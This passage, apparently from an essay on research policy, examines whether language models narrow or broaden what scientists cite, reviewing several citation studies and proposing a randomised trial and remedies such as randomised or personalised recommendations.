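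The experiment does not show famous papers becoming more famous, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in later prompts. A real search engine that ranks papers by citation count would supply this feedback, which drives the Matthew effect. The experiment also does not show why models preferred the originals, which may simply have been better than the machine-written papers. Models agreed much less about the machine-written papers, where the correlation between models was 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the originals. Each model still had favourites among the machine-written papers, but these differed between models.

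### What has happened to published research

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found signs that language models broaden what scientists cite rather than narrow it. They used 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and compared authors before and after their abstracts began to look machine-assisted, with other authors as a control group. After adopting language models, authors were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% fewer citations.

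The researchers also found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to Bing in February 2023, people who reached a large preprint site through Bing opened books 26.3% more often, relative to those who came through Google. They also opened slightly newer and less cited papers. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that models working alone chose papers that were more famous than the ones people had chosen.

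Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that language models caused the changes. People who take up new tools may differ from those who don't, and an abstract written with a model's help doesn't show that a model also suggested the references. The data also end before tools that search and review literature by themselves became common.

Even if models did cause the changes, more variety within each author's references does not guarantee more variety between authors. Suppose two authors used to cite ten famous papers each, with three in common. Both start using a model, and now each cites ten lesser-known papers, with eight in common. The average age and fame of their references would not show that the two lists have become much more alike.

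Hao, Xu and colleagues did find a different kind of narrowing in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Among 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences since 1980, they identified about 311,000 that used AI as a research method. Most of these used techniques older than chatbots, such as neural networks that classify images. They represented each paper's topic as a point in space and measured how widely samples of papers spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for the others. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than those that cited the same non-AI paper. Citations were also distributed more unequally among AI papers, with a Gini index of 0.754 against 0.690 for the others.

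Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. This resembles the hiring trap, in which each choice benefits whoever makes it but the group does worse, though Hao and colleagues cannot fully establish that AI caused either result. The main explanation they suggest is that AI methods need a lot of data, so researchers who use them concentrate on topics where it is plentiful. That could happen even if language models never suggested references.

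More recent work finds little sign that language models have narrowed science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much randomly paired papers differed in terminology, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before. Computer science had been narrowing since long before 2022, and that narrowing slowed slightly. An apparent drop in variety in the health and life sciences came mostly from standard passages about licences and authors' roles.

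Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mainly biomedical. The average number of fields they published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, and more of their references came from outside their own field. The scientists who used AI most in their writing already worked more broadly before 2023, but the gap widened afterwards. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) also found that authors cited more distant work after adopting language models, but found no clear change in the share of references from other domains. None of these results shows whether different authors increasingly cite the same papers.

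### How all the findings could be true

Before a paper reaches a published reference list, someone has to find it, choose it over others, and keep it in the final draft. Alemohammad and colleagues removed the search step and measured only the choice. In practice, a model's search may turn up books and recent papers that an author would have missed, which would explain the results of Kusumegi and colleagues. The model may then recommend the same few items from this wider pool to everyone. Authors might reduce the overlap by adding work they already know and deleting suggestions they don't like.

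A shared preference also need not be a preference for famous papers. The models in the citation test agreed even though they could not see which papers were famous. A shared preference for core methods could still lead to references that are slightly less cited than before.

A randomised trial could follow papers through all three steps. Researchers might ask 300 authors to each review one of ten topics, and randomly assign them to work without a model, with one particular model, or with a model chosen at random from those of several companies. They would record what each search found, what the model suggested and what the author kept. They would then count the references shared by each pair of authors on the same topic, and ask experts to rate the omitted papers without telling them who had omitted each one.

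Leaving the slant alone would look harmful if authors who use models shared many more references with each other than authors who don't, and the omitted papers were as good as the cited ones. If the authors' own changes removed the extra overlap, or the omitted papers were clearly worse, there would be much less to correct. As an easier first step, Kusumegi and colleagues could use the 101.6 million citations they have already linked to preprints to check whether two authors who use models share more references than two who don't when writing on the same topic.

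### Many vendors, similar choices

Users' ability to switch models doesn't justify leaving a bias in place, because other models may share it. Eleven models from three companies neglected many of the same papers, and all 12 shopping agents that Song and colleagues tested favoured Walmart. Fisher and colleagues list competition between models with different slants as one way to approximate political neutrality. This requires the slants to differ, but Americans in a large survey thought nearly all the models leaned the same way.

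Documentation for a single model can't show that other models share its bias. A company could report that the top tenth of papers gets 28% of its model's citations, and readers still wouldn't learn that rival models favour the same papers. An independent body could run identical prompts on every major model and publish a list of what they all leave out.

Correction could reduce the overlap or increase it. Suppose every company adopted the indifferent target for the invented topic and gave the ten famous papers 10% of the citations. All the models could still give the other 90% to the same 20 of the 90 lesser-known papers, because the target doesn't specify how citations are divided within each group. Training every model toward the same target may also make the models more alike. A more direct remedy would be for each model to choose at random among papers it judges about equally suitable.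 Two people with the same question would then get different references, which some users would find annoying, and the developer would have to decide how close in suitability the papers must be.

Letting users set the norms might spread citations more than mixing models does, because people probably differ more in what they want than current models do in what they favour. One author might ask for applied work and another for recent challenges to a theory. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that personalisation could restore some of the benefits of using many algorithms, but the idea is untested for citations. Researchers could try it by adding a different stated aim to each prompt in the test by Alemohammad and colleagues and measuring how much the overlap falls. They should also include a group of real users who can state an aim or leave the box empty, because the model's own bias would still determine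 the citations when the box is empty.
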